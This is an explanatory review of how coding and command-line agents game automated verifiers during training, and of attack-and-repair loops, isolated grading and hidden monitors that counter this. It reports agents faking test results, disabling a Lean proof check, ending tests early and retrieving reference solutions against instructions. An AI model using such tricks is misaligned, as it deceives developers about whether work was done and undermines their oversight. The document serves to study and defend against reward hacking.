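AppWorld's payment tasks would be a good place to start, because Abrich's added assertion already detects duplicate payment requests. A researcher could record the assertion's result for every run while using the original tests for the reward. Detecting a rise in duplicates from 2% to 5% of passing runs would take about 600 passing runs early in training and another 600 late (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Pu and colleagues trained on AppWorld with 259,200 runs across 90 tasks, which is about 8,600 for the three payment tasks if the runs were spread evenly.

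If duplicates stayed rare, Zhang's finding would extend to at least one agent verifier, but if they spread, counts from fixed benchmarks would understate the danger. The same measurement is much harder for coding agents because no single assertion can determine whether a maintainer would accept a patch. People would have to grade a similar number of patches at each stage, and the four maintainers in METR's study reviewed only 296 in total.

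## Whether verifiers can be repaired as fast as agents find gaps

A known gap is often easy to close. Abrich closed one in AppWorld's payment tests by adding a single assertion. But he found it by reading the verifier's code and planting errors by hand, which is hard to repeat across the thousands of tasks a training job may use. Researchers disagree about whether automated search can find the gaps before an agent in training does.

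On the hopeful view, developers can repair a verifier like any other software with security holes. They let a language model attack it, fix the flaws the model finds, and repeat until the attacks fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, attacked ten popular agent benchmarks with a system called BenchJack. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. The researchers then repaired the flaws it found in four of the benchmarks, and the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left after three rounds. All four had sound basic designs, so the result doesn't extend to benchmarks that would need rebuilding. Some developers already prepare training tasks this way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes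 running an attacking agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier. The Qwen Team had removed later code changes from its tasks' project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but the agent still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training would favour the shortcut.

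Partial repairs can also fail. *AuraForge* (2026), a project on training coding agents to write secure code, first hid the saved versions of each codebase that contained the reference solution. Agents kept exploiting the remaining history, so *AuraForge* removed all of it. In a separate test that left the history and the network open, agents retrieved the reference solution in 16% of 5,174 runs, although their instructions forbade it.

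Both sides accept that one round of repair isn't enough. They disagree about whether the supply of gaps runs out.

### An audit of command-line tasks

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line agent tasks from five benchmarks. They told three frontier models to pass each task without doing the work. The models could not read the verifier's code. A model judge classed 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs as cheating. Those 3,632 runs covered 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

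*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reports the same 3,632 runs but only 323 affected tasks out of 1,968 (16%), and 13 of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers count 238 affected tasks in SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, so the later paper's additional affected tasks all come from the Terminal-Bench family, whose collections overlap. The exact share of affected tasks is uncertain, and both figures show only what models can do when told to cheat.

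Many tasks had more than one gap. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents found three unrelated ways to fake the result, and blocking one would have left the other two open.

### Attack, repair and validation

Zeng and colleagues close such gaps with a loop of language models:

1. The software runs the reference solution once and lists the files it changes. A separate, clean sandbox then does all the grading, and only the listed files cross into it.
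2. An attacking model tries up to three times to earn full marks without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code but can't change it. A model judge checks that a success was cheating and not a real solution.
3. A repairing model reads the record of the attack and changes the verifier, the agent's sandbox or the list of files.
4. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change the task. Known correct solutions must still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the verifier must solve the task from the original instruction.
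5. If the repair survives these checks, the next attack targets the repaired version. If it doesn't, the repairing model tries again with the reasons for the rejection.

The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and normally stops earlier if all three attacks in a round fail.

Attacking again after each repair helps because a repair can have its own weaknesses. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the first repair kept the agent's own test files out of the grading. Later attacks interfered with a function the tests relied on, supplied prepared answers for the test cases, and ended the tests early, and each led to another repair. The researchers also tried collecting attacks on the first version of the verifier and repairing it only once. Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in all three attempts against the verifier repaired once, and in none of three against the one repaired repeatedly.

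### More rounds and stronger attackers

Developers want to prepare tasks for models that don't exist yet. Zeng and colleagues imitate this by having a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attack and repair the tasks, then testing the result with stronger models. The table shows three attempts of each kind by Claude Opus 5 at 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Rounds of repair | Attacks that succeed without the verifier's code (%) | Attacks that succeed with the code (%) | Honest attempts that pass (%) |
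|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| 0 (separate sandbox only) | 30.1 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

These results give both sides some support. Without the code, Opus 5 succeeded far less often after the separation and the first five rounds, but the last ten rounds lowered its success rate by only one more percentage point. With the code, its success rate fell by about one point per round after the second. If that pace held, the rate would reach zero after about 60 more rounds.

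Two other strong models also succeeded less often after the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8% without the code and from 82.4% to 49.3% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 23.2% to 8.2% without the code and from 83.3% to 40.2% with it. The SETA tasks, which are closer to what developers train on, were harder to protect. Opus 5 still succeeded there in 35.1% of attempts without the code, down from 90.1%.

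The lower success rates may understate the risk during training, even though an agent in training usually can't read the verifier's code, because it makes far more than three attempts and earns a reward whenever a cheat works. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld training averaged 2,880 runs per task. If an agent finds a certain cheat once in 1,000 runs on average, three attempts will almost never reveal it, but 2,880 runs will include it at least once with a probability of 94%. On the other hand, an agent in training isn't told to cheat. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't show how well the repaired verifiers would hold up in training.

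Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation of models as the agent in training is unlikely to miss what the agent would find, because the two have similar abilities. A developer can also replace the attacker when a new generation arrives. The argument doesn't cover an agent that becomes more capable than the attacker. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop marked one task safe after three failed attacks. Opus 5 then found another way to distort the speed measurement.

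### Why an isolated verifier can still fail

Grading in a separate sandbox stops an agent from editing the tests, but the agent's result still has to enter that sandbox. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two Terminal-Bench 3 runs in which the agent got full marks from an isolated verifier without doing the intended work.

In one run, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every proof. The agent submitted a file containing an invalid proof and a setting that switched off the core check. The verifier rebuilt the project in a clean sandbox, as its developers intended, and accepted the proof. The sandbox could not prevent this because the setting was in the file the agent was supposed to submit.

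In the other run, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers on a public website and converted them to the required format. The result was correct and passed all ten tests. Another agent solved the same task honestly and got the same reward, because nothing in the final file shows how an agent produced it.

Whether the copied answer counts as a false pass depends on what the user wanted. The shop owner would probably be happy with a repair copied from the export software's public repository. Rewarding the copy in training still does harm, because the agent learns to look for published answers, which most users' problems don't have.

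Zheng and colleagues examined 419 episodes of cheating from 178 task packages to see which ones isolation would have prevented. Some gaps let an agent see hidden files, change trusted ones, pass undeclared files to the verifier or control where the score comes from. A separate verifier removed each of these kinds of gap in 82–95% of the affected packages. It removed none of the gaps in which the verifier treats a crash as a pass, or in which passing the tests doesn't mean the agent did what the task intended. The loose export test has a gap of the last kind, since it would accept a file with customers missing whatever sandbox it ran in.

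Some gaps cannot be closed by any change to the verifier. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues record what an agent reads, changes and submits, and have language models review the unclear parts. When they replayed 60 runs with known cheats, the system caught 50, was inconclusive on eight and missed two. It also produced false fails, flagging three of 50 honest runs on tasks with known gaps as cheating.

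### Tests added to existing coding tasks

Tests that cover too little can be repaired by adding more. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a system that generated additional tests for SWE-bench. The new tests overturned 170 of 599 earlier passes (28.4%) on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) on SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues applied the same system to 11,041 passes from the top 30 agents on Verified, it overturned only 105, or about 1%. The two Verified rates probably have different denominators. The system had found weak tests in just 36 tasks, and the original percentages may cover only the passes on those tasks.

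Yu and colleagues' own tests overturned almost a fifth of those passes, lowering the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropping it to fifth place. Their system first adds tests for code that the existing ones never run. A language model then writes wrong patches that still pass, and the system adds tests that reject them. In one Django task, the code must give a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so it accepted 25 patches that fail on a numeric password.

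The newer system found weak tests in 251 tasks, while the older one found them in ten. A search that stops finding weak tests may therefore only have reached the limits of its method, which is consistent with doubts that verifiers can be repaired as fast as agents find gaps.

### False passes against false fails

A stricter test rejects more wrong results, but it can also reject correct ones. Suppose the agent attempts the sales export 100 times, and the owner would accept 50 of the results. Of the 50 wrong runs, 30 crash, 16 drop customers, and 4 keep every customer but garble some amounts.

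| Test | Correct runs that pass (of 50) | Wrong runs that pass (of 50) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The export finishes | 50 | 20 | 0.60 |
| It also has one row per sale | 45 | 4 | 0.82 |
| It matches the reference file exactly | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |

Counting rows catches the missing customers but fails five correct files that end with a row of totals. Exact matching removes the last four false passes but adds 25 false fails. The row count has the highest J.

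False passes that an agent can learn to repeat do more damage than false fails, which favours a stricter test than J alone would. But strictness does the most harm on hard tasks. If only 5% of runs are correct, the chance that a group of eight contains a correct run that passes falls from 34% to 15% under exact matching.

The tradeoff is smaller when a repair checks the right thing. A test that counts only the sales rows would accept the five files with totals and still reject every file that drops customers.

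Nobody has directly measured how many correct solutions the hardened verifiers reject. Zeng and colleagues use the pass rate of honest attempts as a stand-in. If Opus 5 solved the tasks equally well before and after the repairs, and its original passes were all correct, the fall from 93.1% to 91.2% means about 2% of correct solutions now fail. With 306 attempts, a difference that small may be due to chance. Without the checks in step 4 of the loop, the pass rate fell to 71.2%, which under the same assumptions means about 24% of correct solutions were rejected. Even with the checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate on SETA fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, which similarly implies that about 9% were rejected.

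Replaying known solutions can't catch every excessive restriction in a repaired verifier. In one task, all 11 known solutions passed after the repair, but the solving model then wrote a new program that needed a file the repair had excluded. The repairing model included the file again and kept its defences against cheating.

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used a weaker check, testing repairs only against the reference solution. After five rounds, the verifier blocked every attack that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised without hints, but it also rejected all the model's honest solutions because it had disabled a standard function that the reference solution never used. When the researchers relaxed the excessive restrictions, 98% of the honest solutions passed, but so did 61% of the attacks. By the eighth round, the relaxed verifier blocked every attack in the test and still passed 98% of the honest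 solutions.

### What repair, review and hidden checks cost

Recorded model use in Zeng and colleagues' loop cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, $1.65 per SETA task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding preparation and some unmetered calls. Yu and colleagues paid $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened, excluding the labour of inspecting all 500 tasks by hand to find new tests that were too strict.

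Human review costs more per case but can reveal faults that no attacker was looking for. A hidden second check is a test or monitor whose verdict doesn't count toward the reward, so training doesn't push the agent to satisfy it. The table estimates what these methods would cost for a job the size of Pu and colleagues' AppWorld training, assuming a reviewer earning $60 an hour needs 20 minutes per run. The other prices come from different benchmarks, so the totals are rough.

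| Method | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair before training | 90 tasks | $130 |
| Human review | 300 passing runs | $6,000 |
| Hidden check with *BenchShield*'s full audit | 300 passing runs | $1,500–3,000 |
| Hidden check with *BenchShield*'s full audit | all 259,200 runs | $1.3–2.6 million |

Attack and repair costs so little that a developer has little reason to skip it. A reviewer can then check a sample of 300 runs that the verifier passed to estimate how much it missed. If none of them was passed wrongly, the share of wrong passes is very likely below 1%. This assumes the reviewer is reliable. Zheng and colleagues had three people examine each run, which would triple the cost of the review.

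Some hidden checks take much less work than the full audit. An extra software test requires only one more grading, and the part of *BenchShield* that uses no language model finishes in under two minutes. But a hidden check is no longer independent if the developer uses its verdicts as rewards, because the agent then trains against it too.

The Qwen Team combined a model judge that filters out faulty tasks with monitoring of the agent's behaviour. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This suggests that continued supervision can work, although a monitor can count only the shortcuts it detects.

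### An experiment to decide between the two views

Zeng and colleagues left training a model on their repaired verifiers to later work. A decisive experiment would train three groups of agents on the same tasks. The first group would use the original verifiers, the second would use verifiers repaired once before training, and the third would use verifiers that developers repaired repeatedly at regular intervals, with the current version of the agent as the attacker to find gaps. A hidden check and human review of a sample would measure false passes in all three groups. A fixed set of varied correct solutions would show whether the repairs had raised the false-fail rate.

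If the hopeful view is right, false passes should stay rare in the group with a single repair, and each later search should find fewer new kinds of gap. If the doubtful view is right, false passes in that group should rise again as the agent improves, and later searches should keep finding new kinds. Detecting a rise in false passes from 1% to 3% of passes would take about 770 passing runs at each stage, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A verifier that holds against one generation of agents may fail against the next, so the researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with a stronger starting model.
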